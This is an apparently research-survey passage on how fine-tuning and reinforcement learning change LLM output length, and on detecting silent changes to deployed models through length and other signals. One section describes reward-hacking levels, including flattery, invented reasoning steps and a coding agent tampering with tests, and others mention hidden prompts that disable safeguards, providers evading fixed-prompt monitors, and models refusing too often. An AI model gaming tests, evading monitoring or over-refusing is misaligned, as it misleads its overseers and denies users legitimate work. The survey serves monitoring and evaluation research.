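Fine-tuning shortens every response by 30 tokens, and the penalty caps responses at 200 tokens. The refusal replaces the 200-token response with one of 50 tokens, and early stopping cuts the 250-token response to 100. W1 is 30 tokens in every row, so it cannot identify the cause, even when combined with the mean shift. Quantile differences distinguish the causes better but can still be misleading. In the refusal row, the lengths at the three shortest ranks each fall by 50 tokens, although only one prompt got a different response.

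### Refusals that the mean misses

A refusal can be one sentence long even when it replaces a long answer. A model that refuses more often therefore gains a cluster of very short outputs, but the mean length can stay the same if its other answers get longer at the same time.

Suppose that a model always writes 200 tokens. After training, it refuses one request in ten in 20 tokens and answers the rest in 220. The new mean is $0.1 \times 20 + 0.9 \times 220 = 200$, so the mean shift is zero. The two parts of W1 are

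$$S = 0.1 \times 180 = 18, \qquad L = 0.9 \times 20 = 18,$$

and W1 is 36 tokens. The median is worse than uninformative here, because it rises by 20 tokens and suggests verbosity drift. This combination is plausible in practice, since preference training often lengthens answers and can teach refusals in the same run.

The share of responses under, say, 50 tokens would reveal the cluster, but someone still has to read those responses because some short outputs are complete answers. The share would also miss long refusals.

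### Answers that stop too early

Early stopping shortens long answers the most. If training adds a probability $\varepsilon$ of ending at every token, whether or not the answer is complete, an answer that needs $n$ tokens has an average length of

$$\frac{1-(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\varepsilon}.$$

With $\varepsilon$ at 0.1%, answers that need 100 tokens average 95, and about 90% of them are complete. Answers that need 1,000 tokens average 632, and only 37% are complete. A token limit also cuts answers off, but it produces a spike in the length distribution at the limit instead of spreading the endings over many lengths.

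Machine translation has an older, well-studied form of this problem. Many translation systems search for the most probable output, which can be far too short. Suppose a system gives an empty output a 1% probability and spreads the other 99% evenly over 1,000 good translations. Each good translation then has a probability just under 0.1%, so the empty output is the most probable one, even though 99% of random samples would be good.

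In *A Continuum of Generation Tasks for Investigating Length Bias and Degenerate Repetition*, Riley and Chiang (2022) found that length bias affects the most probable output, not the whole distribution. This fits Meister and Cotterell's results for beam sampling. Riley and Chiang varied how tightly the input constrains the output, from translation to fully open-ended generation, and were surprised to find that length bias decreased as the task became more constrained.

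Reinforcement learning can shorten outputs much further. *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026) plots average response length during training on questions about audio. With ordinary GRPO, which had no length penalty, the average fell almost to zero. The paper attributes this to the model learning to answer without reasoning first. The paper's own method, which adds other rewards and a length penalty, kept the length stable. Without the penalty, responses grew uncontrollably.

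### Penalties on long reasoning

The simplest length penalty for a reasoning model gives zero reward to any response that exceeds a fixed limit. Developers had found that this often lowered accuracy. *DLER* (Liu, Dong et al., 2025) attributes the drop to the training algorithm rather than the penalty.

Early in the training runs, about half the prompts had no rewarded response among 16 attempts, mostly because every attempt was too long. Such prompts give GRPO no training signal. Later, all 16 attempts earned the reward for nearly 40% of prompts, mostly easy problems with short solutions. In a run with a 4,000-token limit, the model's responses settled at about 2,000 tokens. The penalty applied only to the upper tail of the length distribution, but training shifted the rest of the distribution as well.

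GRPO's limit on large updates was also a problem because it often blocked updates to rare words such as "wait" and "alternatively", which tend to start a new line of reasoning. DLER loosens that limit, discards prompts whose attempts all earn the same reward, and standardises rewards across the whole batch. Liu, Dong and colleagues report that DLER shortened outputs by over 70% with no loss of accuracy.

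Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-Length Shift*, penalise far fewer responses. They began with problems that a model already solved on every attempt. These problems give GRPO no training signal either, yet responses to them still got longer during training. Words such as "wait" became more common on both easy and hard problems, so they suspect that training on hard problems makes the model hesitate on all problems.

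Dynamic outlier truncation acts only when all 32 attempts at a problem are correct. It cuts any attempt more than three standard deviations longer than the average down to that threshold, then scores the shortened text. Suppose 31 attempts take 1,000 tokens each and one takes 5,000. The threshold is about 3,200 tokens, so the long attempt loses its ending. If the final answer was in that ending, the attempt's reward falls to zero and its advantage to roughly −5.5, while each of the other attempts gets an advantage of about +0.2. The method cut fewer than 0.5% of responses, but average length fell throughout training.

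The table gives accuracy and average token count on AIME 2024 for three sizes of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen. Wu and colleagues ran all the tests, including the test of DLER's released models, with 32 responses per problem and a limit of 32,768 tokens.

| Model size | Before | DLER | Outlier truncation, 4K training limit | Outlier truncation, 8K training limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 30.0% (15,498) | 35.8% (3,354) | 43.1% (3,342) | 52.2% (5,151) |
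| 7B | 55.1% (13,088) | 50.6% (3,241) | 54.8% (2,958) | 62.6% (4,903) |
| 32B | 72.4% (10,299) | not tested | 65.3% (2,622) | 73.2% (4,151) |

In this test, DLER did not fully preserve the 7B model's accuracy on AIME. On the easier MATH-500 problems, accuracy went from 92.2% to 92.4% with 64% fewer tokens. The testers were promoting a rival method, but they used the same settings for every model.

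Outlier truncation explains only a small part of the reduction in length. When Wu and colleagues removed it from the 1.5B run with the 8K limit and kept everything else, accuracy was 51.5% and the average response was 6,879 tokens long. The rest of the training therefore produced about five-sixths of the reduction in length and nearly all of the gain in accuracy. That training still capped responses at 8,000 tokens and gave no reward to a response that hit the cap before giving its answer.

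Truncating responses to every problem, rather than only to those the model always solves, left average length about the same at the same threshold but lowered accuracy to 47.8%. Training collapsed with thresholds of one or two standard deviations.

Penalizing length more directly in the reward can shorten outputs but hurt performance. In the same tests, LC-R1, a 2025 method, roughly halved the 1.5B model's output to 8,000 tokens but reduced its accuracy from 30.0% to 22.9%. *DARTS* (2026), which proposes a way to speed up reinforcement learning, reports that a larger length penalty lowered performance by 2% to 7% across its tasks.

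The upper tail can also shrink while accuracy improves on tasks outside the training set. *GlyphBench* (2026) trained a model on its own reinforcement-learning tasks and tested it on separate reasoning problems with a limit of about 32,000 tokens. The share of responses that reached the limit fell from 22.55% to 6.54%, and the average length fell from about 12,100 tokens to 7,700. If responses at the limit count as about 32,000 tokens each, the others averaged roughly 6,000 tokens both before and after training, so nearly all of the reduction came from fewer responses reaching the limit.

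### A Korean model trained on short answers

Fine-tuning on shorter examples can shorten outputs even without a reward for brevity. *Too Long, Do Re-weighting for Efficient LLM Reasoning Compression* (2026) mixes short, direct solutions with long reasoning and adjusts the balance throughout training. It reports nearly 40% fewer output tokens with no loss of accuracy. But short examples don't always shorten outputs, as the Phi-3-mini case at the start of this report showed.

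*Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (Han, 2026) reports the most detailed test of what makes outputs drift shorter. Han fine-tuned Qwen3.8-27B to answer Korean prompts in short, plain paragraphs instead of long lists. A first attempt with 2,992 examples barely changed the model, because the example answers were nearly indistinguishable from its own. A second attempt with only 519 examples, whose style clearly differed from the model's, cut the median response from at least 1,329 characters to 152.

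To find out what caused the changes, Han trained more versions on the same 519 prompts with different answers. The neutral version learned from the original long answers. The length-matched version learned from the same answers, each cut at the end of a sentence to about the length of the matching style answer. A fourth version learned from short answers that kept expressions of doubt and clarifying questions. Han trained each version three times.

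| Version | Median training answer (characters) | Median output (characters) | Change in answer rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 1,076 | 1,292 to 1,298 | −1.39, −1.60, −1.60 |
| Length-matched | about 143 | 1,300 to 1,314 | −0.58, −0.01, −0.87 |
| Style | 143 | 74 to 152 | +1.34, +0.46, +0.65 |
| Short with doubts kept | 153 | 195 | −0.64, +1.71, −2.52 |

The answer rate comes from KoBBQ, a Korean benchmark of questions about social groups. Some questions leave out the information needed to answer them, so the correct choice is "unknown". The original model chose an answer other than "unknown" for 18.6% of these questions, and the table shows how far each version moved from that figure. Training had not targeted this behaviour. The average gap between the style and neutral versions was 2.34 points, with a 95% interval of 1.18 to 3.60. Two of the three style runs, taken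 individually, were not clearly different from the original model.

The 700-token limit heavily censors the length measurements. On the 637 prompts that Han used to measure style, 74.6% of the original model's responses hit the limit, compared with under 1.3% in each style run, so the KS distance is at least 0.73. For the main style run, W1 is at least 153 tokens, because half the responses had ended by 77 tokens, while at most 25.4% of the original model's had ended before 700, leaving a gap of at least 0.246 between the cumulative curves over 623 tokens. The true W1 is probably several times larger, because the original model's median was 737 tokens when Han reran 150 prompts with a much higher limit.

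### What the length-matched version can attribute to length

The length-matched version shows that short training answers are not enough to make outputs short. Han's conclusion that the length of the training answers did not transfer to the outputs at all is slightly stronger than the data support. In both the neutral and length-matched versions, more than half the responses hit the 700-token limit, so their medians are almost bound to agree. A moderate reduction would not have shown up if the responses still reached the limit.

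A likely reason for the weak effect is that a cut-off answer is identical to the opening of a long one. The model already tends to write such openings, so only the end-of-text token in each example is unfamiliar, whereas the style answers differ from the model's usual output from the first sentence. The fourth version fits this explanation, since its training answers were written to be short and its outputs were short.

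The length of the training answers cannot explain all of the effect of style training on the answer rate. The style and length-matched versions were trained on answers of nearly the same length, yet their average answer rates differed by 1.30 points and their ranges did not overlap.

The experiment cannot isolate the part that length does account for, because cutting the answers off also removed much of their caution. The share of answers expressing doubt fell from 51.5% to 23.5%, and the share with a clarifying question fell from 33.7% to 8.7%. The difference between the neutral and length-matched versions could therefore come from the shorter length or the reduced caution. Han had decided in advance to treat a result between the other two versions as unresolved, and did so. The fourth version was meant to resolve this, but its three runs varied too much.

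Output length is also unlikely to explain the benchmark result. The model only had to pick an option in KoBBQ, and its responses had a limit of 16 tokens in every version.

### When a shorter output has lost content

Output length matters more for another behaviour Han measured, which is whether answers about investments include the statements that Korean industry rules require, such as a warning that the customer could lose money. A strict text-matching program found the required statements in 27.6% of the original model's answers and 6.1% of the style version's. A looser program found a similar drop, from 36.4% to 14.0%.

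Han then instructed both models to write answers of a given length. At 100 and 200 characters, there was no clear difference between them. At 400 and 800 characters, the style version included the statements 3 to 5 percentage points less often. Shorter answers could therefore explain most of the original gap of about 22 points, although this doesn't prove that length caused it. The figures are also uncertain because nobody has checked the two programs against human judgement, and Han could not confirm afterwards which model had produced each set of responses.

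The loss matters because a customer needs the warning whether or not the rest of the answer is correct. A win rate can miss this kind of loss, as the SimPO results showed. The same concern applies to the reasoning models. Wu and colleagues trained only on mathematics, but their 1.5B model's answers to AlpacaEval's general questions also shrank, from 9,493 tokens to 1,887 with the 4K training limit. The length-controlled win rate was about 2% before and after, too low to show whether the answers had lost anything useful.

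On tasks with checkable answers, a shorter output is an improvement if accuracy holds up on the same problems, including the hard ones. With the 4K training limit, the 32B model's average output on MATH-500 fell from 3,557 tokens to 861 while its accuracy stayed at about 94%, so most of the missing text was not needed to reach the answer. On AIME 2024, however, its accuracy fell by 7 points. With the 8K limit, it kept its accuracy on both benchmarks and used less than half as many tokens as before.

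On open-ended tasks, someone has to decide what an answer must contain before anyone can measure whether outputs still contain it. Training can then target that content. Han trained the style version further on answers that included the required investment statements. At every assigned length, the resulting model included these statements 60 to 82 percentage points more often than the original model. When asked for 800 characters, its median answer was 620 characters, compared with 1,062 for the original model.

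## Can length reveal that a deployed model has changed?

Output length can reveal that a deployed model has changed if the new version writes noticeably longer or shorter responses. Length is a weak signal for small changes, and it can't show whether the provider changed the model itself, its instructions or its settings.

Most people who use a commercial model send prompts and receive responses through an API, and cannot inspect the model itself. Providers often offer version-pinned endpoints, which are supposed to keep serving the same model, but *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) notes that third parties mostly do not monitor them.

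*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) gives several reasons to monitor deployed models for changes. A provider may quietly switch to a compressed version of a model to save money. In 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok had three incidents in which a rogue employee or a bad update changed its system prompt. Infrastructure bugs also degraded the responses of Anthropic's Claude that year and went undetected for weeks, although at their peak they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

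Black-box change detection tries to determine whether a model has changed using only its outputs. The user collects a reference sample of responses and another sample later, then tests whether both could have come from the same model.

### Fixed prompts and live traffic

The simplest approach is to send the same prompts each time. If the user's settings also stay the same, any lasting difference in length beyond the noise floor must come from the provider's side.

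A company can also monitor the responses to its customers' real prompts, without generating any extra responses. But customers change what they ask. Suppose 80% of requests are quick questions with 100-token answers and 20% are coding tasks with 600-token answers. The average answer is 200 tokens. If the share of coding tasks rises to 40%, the average rises to 300, even though the model hasn't changed.

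If requests of type $i$ have a share $w_i$ and an average length $\mu_i$, with primes for the later values, the mean shift is

$$\Delta\mu = \sum_i w_i'(\mu_i'-\mu_i) + \sum_i (w_i'-w_i)\,\mu_i.$$

The first sum is the change in length within each type, and the second is the change in length due to traffic. In the example, the first sum is zero and the second is 100 tokens. The split depends on how the categories are defined, because coding tasks could become harder and change the first sum even if the model stayed the same.

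Fixed prompts avoid this problem but cover only a small part of what the model does. A test set of factual questions may miss an update that affects only coding, and a provider that wanted to hide a change could learn to recognise the test prompts.

### GPT-4 between March and June 2023

The best-known study of this kind, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), gave fixed prompts to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 at a temperature of 0.1 and reported average response lengths in characters. Two of the tasks asked the models to reason step by step, one to decide whether a number is prime and the other to count the "happy numbers" in a given range. A happy number is one that eventually reaches 1 when it is repeatedly replaced by the sum of the squares of its digits.

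| Task | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June | Change in GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prime numbers | 638.3 | 3.9 | +22% |
| Happy numbers | 2,163.5 | 10.0 | over +60% |

W1 for GPT-4 is therefore at least 634 characters on the first task and 2,153 on the second. Chen and colleagues did not measure a noise floor for length, but chance could not plausibly produce drops this large. They did rerun the same versions on an opinion survey. Two runs of the same GPT-3.5 version disagreed on 2.8% or 7.0% of answers, depending on the version, while the March and June versions disagreed on 27%.

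GPT-4's responses became much shorter between March and June because the June version did not follow the instruction to reason step by step and gave only an answer. Accuracy on prime numbers fell from 84.0% to 51.1%. The March version scored 59.6% without that instruction, so the missing steps could account for most of the fall.

Between the March and June versions of GPT-4, the average length of responses to 100 sensitive questions fell from over 600 characters to about 140. The share of questions answered directly fell from 21% to 5%, but refusals also became shorter, because the June version apologised and declined without the paragraph of reasons that the March version gave. The drop in length therefore overstates the increase in refusals.

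Length was a poor guide to the seriousness of a change in the coding test. GPT-4's output grew by only 20% between March and June, yet the share of answers that ran and passed their tests as delivered fell from 52% to 10%. The June version had added formatting marks around the code that broke it, a serious failure for a developer whose software ran the output directly. With the extra text removed, 70% of the June answers passed.

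OpenAI had labelled both versions by date, so Chen and colleagues measured the difference between known versions rather than detecting a hidden update. *ChatLog* (2023) came closer to detection by recording ChatGPT's answers every month. ChatGPT's scores on standard language tasks changed noticeably between March and April and again between June and July, but little in between. That pattern suggests two updates, and regular measurements of length could date an update in the same way.

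### Word count as a detector

In *You've Changed*, Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025) tested whether simple text features could reveal a change of model. They asked five OpenAI models for invented reviews, news stories and tweets, and collected 22,000 texts from each model. They measured each text's word count and eleven other features, including sentiment, reading ease, variety of vocabulary and how predictable the text was to GPT-2, an older model. They compared the models using a KS test on each feature.

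With 8,800 texts on each side, word count clearly separated different models, while some more elaborate features, such as reading ease, did not always do so. The models did differ greatly in length. The paper's token totals imply these averages per text:

| Model | Average tokens |
|---|---|
| text-ada-001 | 152 |
| text-babbage-001 | 105 |
| text-curie-001 | 81 |
| text-davinci-003 | 107 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | 284 |

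The first four models are in order of increasing capability, and OpenAI replaced them all with the fifth. Length did not rise steadily with capability, but a user who moved from text-davinci-003 to its replacement would have received texts more than two and a half times as long. W1 between those two models is at least 177 tokens.

A model can also change while a monitor is still collecting text. To simulate this, Dima and colleagues mixed texts from text-davinci-003 and its replacement, and compared mixtures that differed by a small percentage. Word count was the most sensitive single feature.

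| Difference between mixtures | Detected, 11,000 texts | Detected, 22,000 texts |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 97% | 100% |
| 2% | 0% | 84% |
| 1% | 0% | 0% |

The sharp cut-off follows from how mixtures work. If two mixtures differ by a share $\delta$, the gap between their cumulative curves is $\delta$ times the gap between the two models' curves, so

$$D_{\mathrm{KS}}(\text{mixtures}) = \delta\, D_{\mathrm{KS}}(\text{models}).$$

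With $n$ texts on each side, the KS test detects a difference at the 5% level when the measured distance exceeds about $1.36\sqrt{2/n}$, which is 0.018 for 11,000 texts and 0.013 for 22,000. A change that affects only 1% of texts cannot produce a true distance above 0.01, however much it alters their length.

A real monitor would compare fresh samples, so it would probably detect changes near the threshold less reliably. With independent samples, a test at the 5% level should flag about 5% of pairs even if nothing has changed, yet the word-count test flagged none of roughly 100 pairs that differed by 1%. Neighbouring mixtures therefore seem to have shared most of their texts, which removes much of the random variation.

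A complete switch between these two models would be much easier to detect. The mixture results imply a KS distance of about 0.65 between their word counts, which around 30 responses on each side would usually be enough to detect. If a fault sent 16% of requests to a model that differed this much, the KS distance would be about 0.10, and a monitor would need roughly 340 responses on each side for an even chance of detecting the change. The Claude bugs may have changed length far less than that, or not at all.

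### Why repeated tests raise false alarms

Any test, including the permutation test, will eventually raise a false alarm if it is repeated often enough. If an operator tests fresh samples every week at the 5% level and the model never changes, the probability of at least one false alarm in a year is $1-0.95^{52}$, or 93%.

Operators often add each new batch to the earlier data and test everything again. Successive results are then more alike, so the risk of a false alarm still grows, but more slowly than if each batch were tested separately. For a standard test of an average, ten evenly spaced checks raise the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 19%.

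An anytime-valid test keeps the false-alarm rate below its limit however often someone checks the results. Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, built one from a method known as testing by betting. Imagine a gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets that the model has changed. Both the original and the current model answer each prompt, and a scoring function gives their outputs the scores $b$ and $b'$. The gambler's money is then multiplied by

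$$1+\phi(b)-\phi(b').$$

The gambler must choose the betting function $\phi$ before seeing the new outputs. Its values stay between −1/2 and 1/2, so the money can never run out. If the model hasn't changed, $\phi(b)$ and $\phi(b')$ have the same average, so the multiplier averages 1 and the gambler cannot expect a profit.

By Ville's inequality, the probability that the money in such a fair game ever reaches $1/\alpha$ is at most $\alpha$. For a 5% limit, the operator raises the alarm when the money reaches 20 units. The limit covers the whole sequence of bets, so the operator can check after every bet without exceeding it.

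Length could serve as the score. Suppose half of the original model's responses exceed 200 tokens, and let $\phi$ be −0.2 for a response above 200 tokens and 0.2 for any other. The money grows by 40% when only the current model's response is long, shrinks by 40% when only the original's is long, and otherwise stays the same. If 80% of the current model's responses exceed 200 tokens, and the two responses to a prompt are independent, the money grows on 40% of prompts, shrinks on 10%, and typically reaches 20 units after about 36 prompts.

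Richter and colleagues learned $\phi$ from the data instead of fixing it in advance. After each batch, they trained a small neural network on all the earlier scores and used it to bet on the next batch, so the test could adapt to whichever part of the distribution had moved. Dividing each multiplier by $e^{\epsilon}$ also lets their test tolerate any difference up to a chosen size $\epsilon$. Without a tolerance, even a trivial change will trigger the test if it runs long enough.

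The method needs outputs from the original model, which an outsider may be unable to get after an update. A user can save many responses to each prompt beforehand and use each saved response for only one bet.

### False alarms in the behaviour audit

Richter and colleagues tracked toxicity and translation quality, not length. For toxicity, they fine-tuned three open models on unsafe answers and kept ten checkpoints of each. With up to 2,000 outputs per run, the test detected a change even in the Llama 3 checkpoints closest to the original in almost 80% of runs.

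To measure false alarms, they compared each original model with itself, using different random seeds. They ran their own test and a KS test after every 25 outputs, up to 4,000, and repeated this 24 times per model.

| Test | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 1.1 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anytime-valid test | 4.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Repeated KS test | 8.3% | 0% | 8.3% |

These percentages amount to one false alarm in 72 runs for the anytime-valid test and four in 72 for the KS test, so the experiment is weak evidence that their false alarm rates differ. The argument for the anytime-valid test depends on the proof. Checking up to 160 times per run would normally produce more than four false alarms with the KS test. One possible reason it didn't is that both samples came from the same prompts, which makes their scores more alike than those of independent samples.

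### More sensitive signals than length

Other methods can detect much smaller changes. Chauvin and colleagues look only at the first token of each response. At the lowest temperature, a model returns the same first token every time for most prompts, but for some prompts two tokens are almost tied and the model alternates between them. A tiny change in the weights breaks the tie, and the model then returns only one of them.

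They found such prompts on 78% of 131 commercial endpoints. On test models, a test using five prompts with three responses each detected a single step of fine-tuning with a score of 0.87, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. One step would probably barely change the length distribution, so a length test would need a huge sample to detect it.

They also monitored 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and flagged lasting changes on eight. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of these changes. The company had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters. Hourly monitoring would have cost an average of $0.52 per endpoint per year.

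Log probabilities, the scores a model assigns to possible tokens, are similarly sensitive. But according to *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many providers, return them.

A change in the first token shows only that something is different. Measuring length alongside these methods is still useful because length directly affects how much users pay and how long they wait.

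### Changes that look like a new model

A provider can change response length without changing the model's weights, most simply by changing the default settings. Richter and colleagues ran Llama 3 with a higher temperature, a different rule for excluding unlikely tokens, and a limit of 250 new tokens instead of 100. Its toxicity scores moved by 0.0038 on their distance measure, compared with 0.076 for a version trained to refuse less. The same settings could have affected length much more, because the higher limit lets many outputs run longer.

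A change to the system prompt can also look like a new model. Dima and colleagues added one sentence to the system prompt of Llama 3 70B that called the model either the "darkest and saddest" or the "brightest and happiest" ever and told it to ignore the description. They generated 3,000 book reviews in each condition. The KS test on sentiment detected both additions, and even the happy one made the reviews less positive on average. They report no word counts for this experiment, but Poddar and colleagues' test of an instruction to give a minimal answer shows how strongly a prompt can affect length.

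A hidden prompt can be easier to detect than a change to the model. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), all three methods tested reliably detected hidden system prompts meant to disable a model's safeguards, but none reliably detected 8-bit versions of Gemma and Mistral, which store the weights less precisely to save memory.

Reasoning models have another setting, the default amount of reasoning. Raising it can lengthen the reasoning without lengthening the answer, so a monitor should record the two lengths separately. Some endpoints hide the reasoning, which made the first-token method fail on two of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues tried. A monitor can still measure the length of the visible answer.

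A new tokenizer can change the token count even if the text is identical. For example, a 300-word answer is 390 tokens at 1.3 tokens per word and 450 tokens at 1.5, an apparent increase of 15%. Recounting every response with one tokenizer fixes this, but a user can't recount hidden reasoning if the provider reports only its token total.

Users can rule out some of these causes by setting the temperature, token limit and amount of reasoning in every request instead of relying on defaults. They can't control the provider's hardware, software or routing, which Chauvin and colleagues list as possible causes of changed outputs.

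*API-TAIL* (2026) deals with this by measuring how much honest providers differ from one another. It adjusts for differences that resemble a change in temperature, then sets its alarm threshold using many legitimate ways of serving the same model. It met its false-alarm target on all 26 ordinary honest endpoints tested, and a few hundred requests were enough to detect when another model produced 10% of the responses. The method scores how likely each response is rather than its length, but someone monitoring length could calibrate in the same way. They could measure W1 between several trusted hosts of the same open model and raise an alarm only when a later distance clearly exceeds the range of those measurements.

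## Is length drift a useful safety indicator?

Length drift can help a developer decide which models to examine first, but it can't show that a model is safe. Output length often changes when a model exploits its reward, and tracking it takes almost no effort. It can also reveal changes that barely affect a KL estimate. But length changes for harmless reasons too, and a model can become less accurate while its outputs stay about as long as before.

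### What a length alarm would catch

A length drift alarm goes off when the distance between a new checkpoint's output lengths and those of a reference exceeds a threshold. Whether it catches a failure depends on how the model exploits its reward. Wang and colleagues sort reward hacking into four levels. At the feature level, a model exaggerates surface traits that tend to score well, such as wordiness or flattery. At the representation level, it takes shortcuts in its reasoning, such as inventing steps to support a guess. At the evaluator level, it exploits the judge's blind spots, and at the environment level, it tampers with tests, logs or tools.

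Of these, only wordiness directly affects length. A fabricated argument can be as long as a valid one, and a coding agent that rewrites a failing test may write no more than one that fixes the bug. Wang and colleagues cite evidence that models trained on harmless-looking shortcuts can later misbehave in more serious ways. Length drift could then be an early warning if it appears before the more serious misbehaviour.

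Past training runs give mixed evidence on whether a length alarm would go off at the right time. In Park and colleagues' dialogue run, answers got longer both before and after the win rate peaked. An alarm would probably have gone off while the model was still improving, and the length curve alone would not have shown when the improvement ended.

A length-drift alarm would certainly have caught the collapse to one-token responses in Plesner and colleagues' medical run. It would also have gone off for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which became far more accurate as its responses grew longer. It might have missed the June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose coding answers were only slightly longer although far fewer of them worked without changes.

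### How often the alarm would be right

Suppose a developer tests 200 checkpoints, 10 of which have a real problem. The alarm goes off for 8 of those 10 and for 38 of the other 190.

| | Real problem | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 8 | 38 | 46 |
| No alarm | 2 | 152 | 154 |
| Total | 10 | 190 | 200 |

The alarm is right 8 times in 46, or 17%, even though it catches 80% of the problems and wrongly flags only 20% of the sound checkpoints. Sound checkpoints are so much more common that a fifth of them outnumber all the real problems. In general, if a share $p$ of checkpoints have a problem, and the alarm goes off for a share $s$ of those and a share $f$ of the sound ones, the probability that an alarm is right is

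$$\frac{s\,p}{s\,p + f\,(1-p)}.$$

If half of all checkpoints had a problem, 80% of the same alarm's flags would be correct. If only 5% had a problem, an alarm that still caught 8 of them could wrongly flag at most 8 sound checkpoints, about 4% of the sound ones, for at least half of its flags to be correct.

Length drift can save work as an alarm even if most of the checkpoints it flags are sound. Examining the 46 flagged checkpoints would find 8 problems, while examining 46 chosen at random would find 2.3 on average. Adding a follow-up test that takes little effort would raise the share of flagged checkpoints that have problems. If the test catches 80% of problems and wrongly flags 20% of sound checkpoints, and its errors are independent of length, it would flag on average 6.4 of the 8 problems and 7.6 of the 38 false alarms. About 46% of the checkpoints flagged by both would then have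 a problem.

The absence of an alarm is weaker evidence than the 1.3% problem rate among unflagged checkpoints suggests, because only 5% of all checkpoints have a problem. The two missed problems may also barely affect length, in which case larger samples of lengths would not reveal them.

The 80% catch rate and 20% false-alarm rate are assumptions. A developer could estimate the real rates from past training runs whose problems are known, with separate figures for verbosity drift and brevity drift.

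### A length penalty that reduced accuracy

The main evidence against relying on length comes from *Reward Bias Substitution* by Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026). They penalised long answers during training and found that the model became overconfident and less accurate.

They used GRPO to train Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, on general instructions from the UltraFeedback dataset. The reward was

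$$R(y) - \lambda\,\frac{|y|}{100},$$

where $R(y)$ is the score from Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B and $|y|$ is the number of tokens. They set $\lambda$ to 0, 4 or 8, so at the strongest setting every 100 tokens cost 8 points of reward. Each setting had four runs with different random seeds. Every run lasted 600 steps, with four responses to each prompt, a limit of 256 tokens per response and a KL coefficient of 0.02.

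The models then answered two sets of 1,000 test questions. One set came from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. The other came from TriviaQA, which asks for facts that the models had to supply in their own words. For each TriviaQA answer, they also had to state how likely it was to be right.

| | Before training | $\lambda=0$ | $\lambda=4$ | $\lambda=8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average response (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
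| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| AUROC of confidence | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

The calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy among answers with similar confidence. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

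At $\lambda=8$, the changes in TriviaQA accuracy, confidence, calibration error and AUROC were statistically significant, but the change in MMLU accuracy was not. A developer who checked only answer length and MMLU would have concluded that the penalty worked. Training without the penalty left all the confidence and accuracy figures roughly unchanged, so the penalty caused the damage.

Compared with the starting model, the average length changed by +12 tokens without a penalty, −4 at $\lambda=4$ and −22 at $\lambda=8$. An alarm with a threshold of 10 tokens in either direction would have flagged $\lambda=8$, but also the harmless setting without a penalty. It would have missed $\lambda=4$, where confidence and accuracy moved in the wrong direction, though only at or near the edge of significance. An alarm for longer outputs alone would have flagged only the harmless setting. If the evaluation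 also cut responses off at 256 tokens, the true differences in length may be larger.

Average confidence exceeded TriviaQA accuracy by 24 percentage points without the penalty and by 43 at $\lambda=8$. Of this 19-point increase in overconfidence, 15 points came from lower accuracy and 4 from higher confidence.

Lamparth and colleagues think that the penalty discouraged hedging, which takes extra words, and that reward models tend to score confident answers highly. This is plausible, and truncating the training answers in Han's Korean experiment also removed many expressions of doubt. But it explains the small rise in confidence better than the large fall in accuracy. Lamparth and colleagues did not directly test whether the reward came to depend more on confidence, or whether the penalised models refused more questions. Their experiment covers only one model, one dataset and one reward model,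 and the 95% interval for TriviaQA accuracy at $\lambda=8$ runs from 29% to 52%.

They also cite a 2025 study by Miao and others, who applied the same form of penalty with PPO to three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. GPT-4 still preferred the penalised models' answers less often late in training, and the remaining fault was that the models were too cautious and refused too often. Miao and others showed this through examples but did not compare how often the penalised and unpenalised models refused.

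### How removing one bias can introduce another

Lamparth and colleagues use the term "reward bias substitution" for cases in which correcting one bias shifts training pressure onto another. They classify corrections by their effects on the true reward, which is what the developer wants, and on spurious features, which can raise the score without raising the true reward.

| True reward | No other spurious feature changes | Another spurious feature changes |
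|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful mitigation | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

The $\lambda=8$ runs count as harmful substitution if we treat TriviaQA accuracy as the true reward and stated confidence as a spurious feature. In another category, the outcome of a correction depends on the data used to fit it. For example, a length correction might succeed when fitted to human preferences but fail when fitted to an AI judge's.

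Lamparth and colleagues suggest repeating the training with weaker versions of the correction to find the cause of overcorrection. If a weaker version improves the true reward, the original was merely too strong. If none does, the correction removed something useful, such as the detail in longer answers.

### Why a fixed test set cannot separate these outcomes

Developers often check a corrected reward model on a fixed set of prompts and responses, which Lamparth and colleagues call the audit distribution. This check may show that the model's scores no longer depend on length and that it still ranks good responses above bad ones. But Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed from such a set can reliably distinguish between successful mitigation, contaminated success, substitution and overcorrection, even if the set includes the true reward of every response.

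The proof uses three features, which we can think of as length, confidence and quality, each measured in standard deviations. The reward model adds them up, but the true reward is quality alone. The features are independent in the audit set, so the correction removes only length from the sum.

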